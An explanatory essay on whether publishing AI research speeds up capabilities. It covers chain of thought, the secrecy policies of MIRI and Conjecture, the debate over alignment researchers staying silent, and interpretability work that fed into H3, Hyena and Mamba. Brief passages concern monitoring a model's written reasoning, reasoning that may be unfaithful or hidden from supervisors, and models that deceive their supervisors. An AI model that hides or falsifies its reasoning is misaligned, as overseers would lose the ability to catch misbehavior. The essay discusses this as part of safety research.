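The size threshold applies to prompting, but a developer can also train a model on examples of written reasoning so that it reasons this way unasked. Work of this kind followed quickly once the technique had a name. Gwern's directory lists *STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning*, a 2022 paper by Zelikman and colleagues, and a 2023 paper by Hsieh and colleagues on using such reasoning to train small models that outperform larger ones. If the players' discovery had attracted serious attention in 2020, some of this work might have started earlier.

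Christiano asked the Conjecture authors what large gain had ever come from training models in this way, and said that it was not part of ChatGPT or of the programming models Codex and AlphaCode. They answered that nobody outside OpenAI knew how it had trained ChatGPT. The Conjecture authors turned out to be closer to the truth about the importance of such training. Gwern writes that by 2023 training on written reasoning had become standard and had produced large gains in capability, and the reasoning models of 2024 went further still. But the importance of the idea does not show that discussing it publicly sped up AI by much.

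### How much time the gap was worth

The Conjecture authors thought that even a short delay could matter a great deal, because progress compounds. They illustrated this with a graph in which a small early gain leads to a much earlier arrival of dangerous AI. Shah's objection was that ordinary exponential growth does not work like that. Suppose ability *C* grows as

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ e^(*kt*)

and a discovery multiplies it by 1 + *g*. From then on ability is *C*₀(1 + *g*)e^(*kt*), which is the original curve moved earlier by

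ln(1 + *g*) / *k*.

This expression does not include the date of the discovery, so the time saved is the same whether the discovery came early or late. If ability doubles every twelve months and the discovery adds 10 per cent, every later level arrives about seven weeks sooner. Shah advised asking how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress, and ignoring compounding.

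The authors replied that the graph was only meant to build intuition, and gave a financial example. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion that grows by 20 per cent a year, that money becomes about $12 billion after ten years, and a later discovery leaves less time for growth. Shah asked why the value should be in dollars, and why a discovery should be worth the same whenever it came. His objection holds if the growth rate, *k*, stays fixed. If early investment raises *k* by bringing in people who would otherwise have done something else, an early discovery gains more time than a late one. Another commenter thought the authors' conclusion might also hold if growth is faster than exponential. Nobody in the exchange had data to decide between these models.

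Christiano argued that "nobody has thought of chain of thought" is a poor reason for progress to be slow, because it is so easy to fix. A chip factory takes years to build, whereas an engineer can try a new prompt the day she hears of it. By mid-2022 the field could use chain of thought about as well as if it had known of it since 2020, and had lost mainly the work it might have built on the technique in the meantime. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies technological progress, was more cautious about whether fields catch up in general. In the group's preliminary and unpublished data, a large advance did not seem to affect the rate of progress afterwards, so a field that gets ahead early may stay ahead.

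The time a disclosure gains is roughly the delay multiplied by the share of progress that depends on the finding. If one twentieth of progress depended on written reasoning, the 18 months between the first posts and the paper by Wei and colleagues set progress back about 27 days. If the share was one fifth, the setback was 110 days. If we count the gap only from when DeepMind had Gopher, the figures fall to about 20 and 79 days. These shares are guesses. But for the gap to have set progress back half a year, a third of all progress in that period would have had to depend on chain of thought, and Christiano attributes recent progress in language models mainly to greater scale and efficiency. The word "drastically" is hard to defend on any of these numbers.

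Earlier publicity could have had a larger effect only by speeding up later systems. If companies could build reasoning models only after the prompting trick became famous, then making it famous in 2020 might have brought those models forward by as much as 18 months. But the first prominent reasoning model came 32 months after the paper by Wei and colleagues. Chips, models and training methods all improved a great deal in that time, and OpenAI could have been waiting for any of these improvements.

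### A product without its recipe

OpenAI released that model, o1, in September 2024. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) describes users entering a competition maths problem and watching lines of "thinking" scroll past for a dozen seconds before the model answered. To many people, it looked as though a model had learned to reason overnight. The lines did not show the raw reasoning, which OpenAI hid, and the company did not publish how it trained the model.

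Even so, competitors could see from o1 that a model which reasoned at length before answering was good enough to sell. This observation about capabilities was valuable to them, and OpenAI could not have withheld it without withholding the product.

Another reason to hide the raw reasoning was that rivals could have trained models on it. Developers were already training models on written reasoning, so a large supply of it from the strongest model available would have been useful.

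In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, along with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1: Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*. The main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and receives a reward for the successful ones. This suits maths because a program can check the final answer, and nobody has to write worked solutions for the model to copy.

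An open model of the same kind therefore appeared about four months after the closed product, whereas Meta had needed two years to match GPT-3. DeepSeek and Alibaba, another Chinese company, had responded even sooner, offering models that displayed their reasoning before the end of 2024.

DeepSeek's model came out four months after o1, whereas the first model to follow GPT-3 took a year. DeepSeek's model may have been well under way before o1 appeared, so the timing doesn't establish that o1 showed DeepSeek what to build.

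DeepSeek also had plenty of public research to draw on, some of it from OpenAI itself. Gwern's directory shows how much had been published by then. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained one model to check another's solutions to maths word problems, and in 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues, appeared in 2023, as did *Math-Shepherd*, which describes a method for checking and reinforcing steps without human labels.

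If DeepSeek began only after seeing o1, it learned from the launch that a large effort would be worthwhile, and OpenAI's secrecy about the recipe delayed it by four months at most. If DeepSeek was already at work, the launch may have done little more than add urgency, and the secrecy may not have delayed it at all. Either way, hiding the recipe gave OpenAI very little extra time ahead of a capable competitor. The launch could still have had a large effect through investment, because, as *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* recounts, reasoning models quickly became an industry standard.

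DeepSeek's openness also helped outside researchers, who could now examine a strong reasoning model for themselves. Within the year, Chua and Evans had published a study of whether R1 and similar models are more faithful, meaning that what they write reflects how they reach an answer. This matters for safety because a supervisor who reads a model's reasoning to catch misbehavior needs that reasoning to be genuine. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that training models to write out their reasoning makes them more accurate, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside them. Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether it is when a company shows only an edited version of the reasoning.

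Models may also come to write down less of their reasoning. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, uses a technique called "recurrent depth" to reason outside the usual step-by-step sequence, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). If the report is right, part of the working memory that GPT-3 had to keep in its written text may now be inside the model, where a reader cannot follow it. Geiping and colleagues had already published a paper on a recurrent-depth approach in 2025, but competitors learned from the report that OpenAI apparently thought the technique worth using in its new model.

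## Secrecy rules among alignment researchers

Conjecture already had a written secrecy policy when its staff cited chain of thought as a reason to say less about what models can do. Other alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, had adopted one earlier. These rules began inside organisations, where colleagues could still talk to one another. Later authors extended them to anyone with an idea about AI, including people without such colleagues.

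### A research institute stops publishing by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, California, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to the question of how open researchers should be about potentially dangerous work.

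MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), written mostly in the voice of its executive director, Nate Soares, describes the institute's search for a different foundation for AI. Today's AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted a foundation that would make a system's workings easier to understand and its aims easier to set. It did not publish the technical details.

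Soares worried that a theory for making AI easier to direct might also help people make it more powerful, but he couldn't tell whether it would. He compared two possibilities. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound for every number, protects users against rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, Soares thought it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats from other pictures, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Since it might take years to find out which kind of discovery MIRI had made, Soares favoured waiting before sharing its work, possibly for a very long time. He conceded that the worry matters less if existing methods are about to produce AGI, because a new theory would then have little time to influence anyone. MIRI's staff disagreed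 about how soon that might happen.

Concern about acceleration was only part of the reason for the rule. Researchers at MIRI had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a long and tedious process. Under the new rule, a researcher could share an idea with a colleague and put off judging whether it was dangerous until someone wanted to publish it. That judgment could take a long time. According to one forum comment, MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to disclose logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, even though the theory had no practical engineering use.

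Soares also thought outsiders would lose little, because most of the work was still too confused to help them. He compared it to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which other physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into equations. Writing for outsiders also took time he would rather spend on research.

MIRI expected its secrecy policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money, get useful criticism and work with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems. It described these drawbacks as substantial, but still expected its research to go significantly faster overall.

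Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether the staff had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He did not mention secrecy as a possible cause, though it could have contributed to poor execution or a wrong theory, since an outside critic might have caught a mistake. Soares said he had lost hope partly because progress was slow, which fits poorly with the prediction that secrecy would speed up the work. But the same kind of research might have gone even more slowly in public, and MIRI had no second team working openly for comparison.

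If the private ideas did not work, publishing them would probably have done little to bring stronger AI closer, though nobody could have known that in 2018. Publishing a failed attempt can still save other people from repeating it. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that, for some research areas, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried, whether it worked or why. MIRI continued to publish some theoretical work, but warned that it was not representative of its research as a whole.

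### Conjecture's written procedure

MIRI announced a default and left the details to its staff. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) gives a procedure, which the company copied from an internal document and posted on a public forum. Some of Conjecture's founders came from EleutherAI, where they had found it hard to contain sensitive findings in a group anyone could join.

Conjecture's policy covers information that could help others build stronger AI, but not information that would merely embarrass the company. Its first examples are code, techniques and theories that make training networks faster. Conjecture also wanted to hide which published techniques it was using or even interested in. An engineer at another company who had read about a technique and dismissed it might try it after hearing that Conjecture took it seriously. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

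Conjecture also worked out why it could not simply trust all its employees with everything. If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is

0.95^30 = 0.21.

If each person is 99 per cent reliable, the chance that the secret is kept rises to 74 per cent, and at 90 per cent reliability it falls to 4 per cent. A company that wants to be 90 per cent sure of keeping a secret can tell only two people who are each 95 per cent reliable, or ten who are each 99 per cent reliable. These figures assume that leaks are independent, and Conjecture did not measure anyone's reliability.

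When a project begins, its leader meets an "infohazard coordinator". At Conjecture, this was the chief executive, Connor Leahy. They discuss what the project covers, where information about it already exists, who knows about it and who should know. They then give the project one of three labels. Anyone can ask to make a project secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Any new project that could conceivably lead to progress in capabilities is supposed to start as secret.

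| Label | Who may know | What a wider release requires |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as another safety organisation | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree to make it public |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing further, and Conjecture assumes that it can't take the information back |

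To add someone to a secret project, a member first asks the project leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settles any objection and may veto even a unanimous choice. The rules for sharing private information are lighter. An employee checks whether anyone in the other person's group already knows, explains which groups have access, and tells colleagues afterwards that the conversation took place. Staff are supposed to share both secret and private information by word of mouth where they can.

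Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and two other alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, as the trusted outsiders who would vote on publication, but none had yet confirmed. Christiano later had a dispute with Conjecture's staff. Anyone who leaks on purpose loses their job, whatever their rank. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, or a deputy does if the coordinator is under suspicion.

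This procedure prevents the unilateralist's curse, in which a single optimist publishes alone, but creates the reverse problem by letting any single pessimist on the project block publication. Suppose a finding is harmless and each of ten members has an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising that. All ten would agree only 35 per cent of the time, so Conjecture would keep the finding private in about two cases out of three. One reader of the policy similarly noted that a secret becomes harder to release as more people know it. Another thought that a busy coordinator could easily delay a research team by two months. Conjecture was willing to err towards secrecy because it thought a leak could be catastrophic.

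Conjecture also expected the rules to be hard on its staff. Many of them were young immigrants who saw few people outside work, and secrecy would stop them from discussing much of their thinking with colleagues. The company treated this as a security problem as well as a personal one, since lonely or stressed people are more likely to reveal secrets. It considered mixing secret projects with open ones, and giving each secret team a confidant who knew only roughly what the team was doing.

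Conjecture gave three reasons for publishing the policy. Outsiders could hold the company to it. Other organisations with similar rules could speak to Conjecture more freely, because each side would know what the other might pass on. And readers might suggest improvements. The second reason may matter most, because it offers some of the benefits of openness without publication. But between organisations the policy relied mainly on reputation. Conjecture thought this was enough because the field was small and a known leaker would find it hard to repair their reputation. A reader asked for a progress report after six months, and noted that it might be hard for the company to write one without leaking something.

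### What happens to an idea that nobody can check

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, wrote in 2023 that he had once found the case for such secrecy fairly convincing but changed his mind after seeing it in practice. His main objection was that secrecy removes the feedback that would show an idea is weak. Many clever ideas in machine learning don't work, or work in a small test but fail in a large model, and the only way to find out is to try them. A researcher who believes she has a dangerous idea may not test it, because testing it would be capabilities work. She may not search the literature thoroughly either, because she doesn't intend to use the idea. She then keeps believing she has discovered something powerful, and concludes that dangerous ideas are easy to find.

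People had told Millidge many times that they had an idea that might substantially advance AI, and when he finally heard it, he recognised something that had been in the literature for years, with very mixed results. He also warned that a gap in the literature is weak evidence that nobody has tried an idea. Journals and conferences rarely accept reports of failure, so several doctoral students may have tried the idea and abandoned it.

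Millidge's second objection was that secrecy can confer status. A person who claims to have a dangerous idea seems brilliant and responsible, and nobody can contradict the claim without hearing the idea. Inside an organisation, access to secrets becomes a sign of rank. Leaders can also defend a decision by saying the real reasons are too dangerous to share. He thought most of this happened without bad intentions, but that a dishonest leader could use the secrecy rules to keep employees from telling each other what they know.

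He would call an idea hazardous only if it met all four of these conditions:

1. Strong empirical evidence shows that it advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
2. It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
3. The machine learning community does not already know about it.
4. There is no reason to expect it to affect safety differently from capabilities, because it has no implications for safety.

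Chain of thought is a useful test of this standard. The players' anecdotes of 2020 did not meet the first condition. The tests by Wei and colleagues did, but similar methods were already in print, and written reasoning also gives a supervisor something to read. The idea therefore did not clearly meet the third or fourth condition. Under Millidge's conditions, neither the players nor the academics needed to keep quiet. Someone who agrees with Christiano that the idea was bound to spread would think that is right, while Conjecture's staff would conclude that the conditions are much too weak.

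The second condition is the hardest to apply. Alignment researchers often can't afford to test an idea at scale, and whoever runs the test learns about the idea too. An idea could therefore seem harmless until a large company proves that it isn't. But the expected damage from an untested idea is usually small. If an idea has one chance in a hundred of saving the field a month, publishing it brings stronger AI closer by about seven hours on average. Some ideas might save much more than a month, and Millidge himself would not publish a new technique that made training a hundred times faster.

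One reply to him is that a researcher who has other work to do loses little by waiting. She can put aside an idea that may be unsafe, work on something plainly safe and come back to the question later. At least one MIRI-funded researcher worked in roughly this way. The institute's rule did not directly affect this researcher, who published the vast majority of results and did not pursue lines of work that seemed likely to increase risk.

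This reply works well for a researcher with ten ideas, one of which is doubtful. It is weaker when the doubtful idea is her best one, or when an organisation's main project is secret, as MIRI's was. It also leaves out the people who would have built on the idea. Millidge thought that scientific progress comes from large numbers of contributors, most of whom nobody could have picked out in advance. He argued that if only the machine learning experts of 2012 had been allowed to see new results, almost everyone who has contributed since would have been shut out. The same would apply to alignment if the field shared its results only with a trusted few, who would also soon have more ideas to review than they could manage.

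### A call for individuals to stop

In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake asked people to stop publishing ideas and research about AI on LessWrong or in papers. She wanted trusted alignment researchers to share them privately, and everyone else to post material that helps readers reason better or recognise that they are working on capabilities.

She argued that alignment researchers have to succeed before others build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so a disclosure should be judged by whether it helps alignment more than capabilities. She expected that almost none would. There are more capabilities researchers, and they have more resources. An alignment method has to work exactly as intended, while an insight about how AI systems work is useful to anyone who wants to build one. She also suspected that alignment researchers were better at working things out for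 themselves, and so gained less from other people's posts.

Her answer to people who would only be repeating something public was that an idea can be more or less widely known, and if it is 85 per cent of the way to common knowledge, she would rather not take it to 87. She thought labelling an idea as dangerous didn't help, because readers would still learn from the label which ideas are powerful.

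Leake acknowledged that no suitable private channel for sharing ideas existed, and advised people to keep them to themselves until one did. She suggested that anyone who would find this too hard stop thinking about AI and take up a computer game. MIRI had made its research private partly so that its researchers would stop censoring their own thoughts. Someone who followed Leake's rule without a private group of colleagues to talk to would have the same problem of self-censorship.

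Her replies to readers were more moderate than her post. She thought it mostly good to publish work on which goals to give an AI system, as opposed to how to make the system adopt them. She also said she wanted people to weigh whether to publish, because many did so out of habit.

Several alignment researchers answered that fear of speaking already does more damage than careless posts. One thought people had become too frightened even to think about capabilities, so they failed to learn how the best capabilities researchers expect to reach AGI. That knowledge is valuable to anyone trying to make AGI safe. Newcomers with nothing published also have no way to show their ability. Academics, whose support has mattered in persuading governments, can't easily join a field that doesn't publish.

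They also doubted that an idea alone is worth much to a company, because engineers have more ideas than they can try and tend to ignore a new one unless it comes with experimental results or from someone they respect. The valuable part is knowing which ideas work, and the history of chain of thought fits that view. One critic added that if Leake considered nearly all alignment research useless for alignment, as parts of her post suggested, she should argue for stopping it, and whether it was published would hardly matter.

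### Counting the people on each side

One commenter used rough numbers to compare the effects of secrecy on safety and capabilities. More than ten times as many people seem to be working directly on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally able, progress in capabilities would speed up by less than 10 per cent even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities and tried as hard as possible to advance them. If not publishing slowed safety researchers by half, they would be giving up 50 per cent of their speed to prevent a speedup of less than 10 per cent in capabilities.

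Leake had already said that her argument depends on the balance of help to each side, not on safety researchers having unusually good ideas. That standard is reasonable, but the same contribution saves more time for a small field than for a large one. Suppose that safety researchers produce 100 units of progress a year and capabilities researchers produce 1,000, and that a paper adds one unit to safety and two to capabilities. The paper appears to fail Leake's test because it helps capabilities twice as much, but it saves the whole safety field about 3.7 days of work and the capabilities field less than 18 hours. If the question is which side finishes first, she should want her colleagues to publish it. With these numbers, withholding a paper is the better choice only if it helps capabilities more than ten times as much as it helps safety.

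The same comparison works for the two fields as a whole. Let *g* be the fraction by which publishing safety work speeds up capabilities, and *h* the fraction by which silence slows safety down. Silence improves safety's speed relative to that of capabilities only if

1 − *h* > 1 / (1 + *g*), which is the same as *h* < *g* / (1 + *g*).

If *g* is 10 per cent, the commenter's upper limit, silence is worthwhile only if it slows safety research by less than about 9 per cent. If *g* is 2 per cent, which may be more realistic for people who aren't trying to advance capabilities, the limit is just under 2 per cent. The commenter's figure of 50 per cent was a guess, but the conclusion holds as long as silence slows safety research by at least a tenth.

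The 10 per cent ceiling is more open to question because it is based on the number of people involved, and a few people's discoveries have sometimes had very large effects. Leake's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and in her view it allowed OpenAI to turn an odd text predictor into a very useful product. If one such method sped up capabilities by 30 per cent, silence would be worthwhile even if it reduced safety research by up to 23 per cent.

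The commenter was sceptical of that example. He agreed that safety research could speed up AI substantially if it did more for capability and profit than work aimed directly at them, but he did not believe that it did. He thought it plausible that people worried about AI risk had brought advanced AI closer, mostly by taking jobs working directly on capabilities.

Even if he is right about ideas, the comparison of staff numbers doesn't limit how much published work could speed up AI by attracting investment, because a method that helps sell a product can attract billions of dollars. Another commenter made this point in the same discussion, arguing that the market's response to useful applications was a large part of the danger. This is a better reason to keep quiet about methods that make AI more profitable than about alignment theory.

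The size of *h* is also uncertain. MIRI expected it to be negative because it believed that secrecy would make its own researchers faster, but the outcome gives that belief little support. Sharing results privately could keep *h* small without publication. One of Leake's critics suggested that researchers form trusted groups, discuss results internally and release them in stages, as many alignment organisations already do. Estimates of *g* differ most for research on how to look inside a model.

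The calculation also measures only relative speed. Someone who thinks governments need more time to act might value a delay even if it slows safety research by the same proportion. Publishing with *g* at 2 per cent would bring forward an AI system ten years away by about ten weeks. A critic of Leake's post pointed out that extra weeks are worth having only if people use them well, and he expected the amount of useful research to fall sharply if everybody stopped publishing.

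### Keeping other people's secrets

Private sharing works only if the listener keeps quiet, and alignment researchers disagree about what is dangerous. For example, the researcher with the test-writing script won't tell a colleague about it in confidence if she expects him to think it is trivial and see no harm in writing a post to say so. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* proposes that if someone tells you something they consider dangerous to spread, you keep it to yourself even if you think they are wrong.

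Nobody knows whose view of AI risk is correct. So if researchers keep secret only what they themselves consider dangerous, either the truly dangerous information gets out along with the rest, or people talk only to those who already agree with them.

Taken literally, the rule would let a stranger stop you from ever mentioning birds by declaring them dangerous. So it has an exception that lets you speak if you already knew the thing or later find it out through your own work. One reader misunderstood the exception and, after others corrected him, restated the rule more exactly. If someone tells you something, you must not pass it on until the date when you would have learned it without being told, so the colleague who would have found the script himself in a week has to keep quiet for a week.

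This rule is much less demanding than Leake's. People can still publish their own work, and they promise to keep an idea secret only until they would have found it themselves. But they have to estimate when they would have found something they already know. As acknowledged in the post, a hint can also steer someone's research until he rediscovers the idea and sincerely believes he got there alone.

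The rule doesn't answer Millidge's objection about feedback. The colleague can tell the researcher that her script is nothing new, but he can't ask anyone else whether he is right. If both are wrong, they will stay wrong for longer. Still, she could ask one person, which is more than Leake's advice would have allowed.

### MIRI since the change of strategy

MIRI has since moved away from the kind of work its rule was meant to protect. According to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, the institute changed course in 2023 because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now prioritizes policy and public communication, and wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. A member of its communications team, replying to a forum post by Roko, wrote that it still does some alignment research, though much less than before. Its best-known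 recent product is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public.

In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader said that the institute had withheld most of its work for fear of infohazards, which seemed a poor way to raise money from the public. He asked for a list of its projects and what each had cost, with at least the working hours and general type of any that were too dangerous to describe. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own view, answered that the institute had made its research closed by default years earlier because it feared accelerating AI, but he thought the reader gave this too much weight. He said that MIRI published no complete list of projects and costs because it wanted to be free to try unusual things without justifying each one in detail, not because of that policy.

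Asked which projects had failed, Sabien named a large research push in 2020 and 2021, which he said had produced "(essentially) nothing", though he still considered it the right bet. He did not describe the idea. When the reader asked what such projects showed about the team's ability to carry out future ones, Sabien replied that he couldn't offer comparisons that would help an outsider judge. MIRI had predicted in 2018 that donors would find it harder to tell whether its work deserved support, and Sabien accepted that donors who want to know exactly what they are paying for should give it less.

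## Whether interpretability findings help build stronger models

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a network learned in training to work out how it arrives at its answers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares the goal to a highly precise MRI scan of a model, and hopes the field can achieve this before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Such a scan might expose a model that deceives its supervisors, but it might also show an engineer which parts of the model waste computing power, or which skill a cheaper design lacks.

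The second possibility was mostly theoretical until December 2022, when a group largely from Stanford University published a new design for language models and cited Anthropic's interpretability work as an inspiration.

### Induction heads and the recall tasks

Nearly all large language models are transformers, whose main component is attention. For each token, attention compares it with all the earlier tokens and copies information from those that match best. A model has many attention heads that do this in parallel. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, studies heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. It argues that these induction heads account for most of a model's ability to pick up a task from its input.

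Suppose a story introduces Mrs Okafor, and a page later the word "Mrs" appears again. The model needs two layers to predict "Okafor". In the first, a head labels each token with the one before it, so "Okafor" is labelled "comes after Mrs". In the second, the induction head finds the label that matches the current token, "Mrs", and copies "Okafor" as its prediction. This also works for a name the model has never seen.

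Researchers can test this skill with small tasks. In associative recall, a model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then the letter "a", and has to answer "2". In the simpler induction task, it has to recall the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. A two-layer model is enough for both tasks, so a researcher can try out a new design without paying to train a large model.

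### What the Stanford group built

Attention is expensive on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. State space models are a cheaper alternative. They read the text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, the state, which they update at each token:

*x*ᵢ = *A* *x*ᵢ₋₁ + *B* *u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the new token, *x*ᵢ is the state, and *A* and *B* are learned in training. These models did well on audio but poorly on language. To find out why, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) tested two existing kinds, S4D and Gated State Spaces, on the recall puzzles. Both did badly. The group concluded that the models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens across the text. It designed a layer called H3 to supply both.

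H3 computes three signals from the text, *Q*, *K* and *V*, and combines them as

*Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the puzzle above, the shift component remembers the previous token. When the model reads "2" just after "a", the inner multiplication lets the "2" through to the diagonal component, which stores it. When "a" comes round again, the outer multiplication releases the "2". The work this takes grows with *N* log *N* for a text of *N* tokens, whereas attention's grows with *N*². Going from 1,000 tokens to 8,000 multiplies attention's comparisons by 64, but this part of H3's work by only about 10.

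The group then trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | | |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
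| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | |

H3 solved the puzzles and nearly matched the transformer on real text, which suggests that the puzzles measured something important. They were a rough guide, though, since S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both puzzles but did slightly worse on real text.

The last column, which matters most for the question of acceleration, gives results for hybrid models, in which two of the twelve layers used attention. The H3 hybrid beat the transformer by a full point. But the hybrid built on Gated State Spaces, a design that had barely beaten chance on the induction task, came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. Without attention, the gap between the two designs was 3 points, so a layer designed for recall added very little once a model had two attention layers to do the recalling.

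Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a public collection of training text, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. The paper's other main contribution, a faster way of running such layers on graphics chips, drew on earlier work on efficient attention, not on work on induction heads.

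An overlapping group followed with Hyena, which uses no attention. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) added puzzles such as counting and simple arithmetic, and made the old ones harder. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2 per cent, while H3 and three other designs without standard attention scored below 3 per cent. The designs also ranked in the same order on the puzzles overall as on the Pile. If that holds up, researchers could use the puzzles to reject bad designs early with little compute, which is probably the most direct way this line of work could speed up research.

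On real text, Hyena roughly matched a transformer with 355 million parameters, with a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1, and took about a fifth less computation to train. That saving did not fully translate into speed, because Hyena used the hardware less efficiently. It was faster than the fastest version of attention only on texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and the comparison used texts of about 2,000. At 64,000 tokens it was a hundred times faster. The group did not test language models above a billion parameters.

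### What the papers owe to interpretability

Fu and colleagues credit Olsson's work with inspiring their puzzles, and Poli and colleagues call theirs "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks". The Hyena paper also cites Olsson's work as evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do, which gave the team a reason to look for a replacement for attention.

Olsson and colleagues influenced H3 more narrowly than this suggests. The H3 paper credits the associative recall test to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and colleagues, six years before Olsson's, and describes the layer as loosely inspired by linear attention, an older attempt to reduce the computation attention requires. Olsson and colleagues instead supplied a reason to think that this test, out of the many a designer could choose, measured something language models depend on.

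*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post, brought the two papers to the attention of people worried about acceleration. Its main quotation from the H3 paper comes from an appendix about how ordinary attention solves associative recall, so it is weak evidence of where H3 came from. The post also quotes the Hyena team as saying that their work "would not have been possible" without research on how transformers work. That sentence is not in the acknowledgments of the paper's April 2023 version, although the body of the paper credits the same research in more restrained terms.

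The case study concluded that the two papers would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, because this type of design seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. It still argued for caution, because the papers were a real example of understanding models helping to make them more capable. But it also said that interpretability was probably crucial for alignment and that keeping it private would have serious downsides, and it ended without a firm view on whether publishing was worth it.

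### From Mamba to the hybrids of 2026

Within a year, the case study's forecast began to look less reliable. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) used two puzzles to explain what was still wrong with state space models. One was the induction task, for which they cited Olsson, and the other was selective copying, a variation on a task from 2016. Earlier state space models applied the same update to every token, so they couldn't keep some tokens and ignore others. Mamba's update depends on the token, so the model can store a name and skip the filler around it. Its basic block combines the H3 design with a standard part of a transformer.

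A Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. Mamba also solved the induction task on sequences of more than a million tokens. A forum reader pointed out that this last result slightly overstates Mamba's ability, because its fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information. Unlike a transformer that keeps the whole text in memory, Mamba can't repeat a sufficiently long text in full.

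Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher who had played down H3 in the comments on the case study, partly changed his mind after reading the Mamba paper. He called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete side effects on capabilities. He and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had previously argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve the best models, and he now found that argument substantially weaker. He still didn't think interpretability deserved much of the credit, since people had studied models on toy tasks long before.

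By 2026, several large models that anyone can download used relatives of these layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes how some of them are put together. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 20 recurrent layers, which need less computation, and 7 full-attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use three recurrent layers for each attention layer, so the largest has 45 recurrent layers and 15 attention layers. The 56-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron-H has 54 layers of Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, and 10 of attention. The companies behind the strongest closed models don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use similar layers.

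The case study was right that H3 and Hyena would not become dominant, but it dismissed this type of architecture too quickly. The recurrent layer in Qwen3.5 started as an improvement on Mamba-2, which descends from Mamba, which borrowed from H3. The connection to induction heads is harder to find. These layers also descend from linear attention, which dates from 2020, two years before Olsson's paper. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares three recurrent layers in otherwise identical hybrid models with 31.6 billion parameters, and at that scale it uses ordinary tests of knowledge, code, maths and common sense. Researchers still use the small puzzles to look for weaknesses. For example, *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025), which cites Olsson's paper, uses artificial data to probe Mamba's limits.

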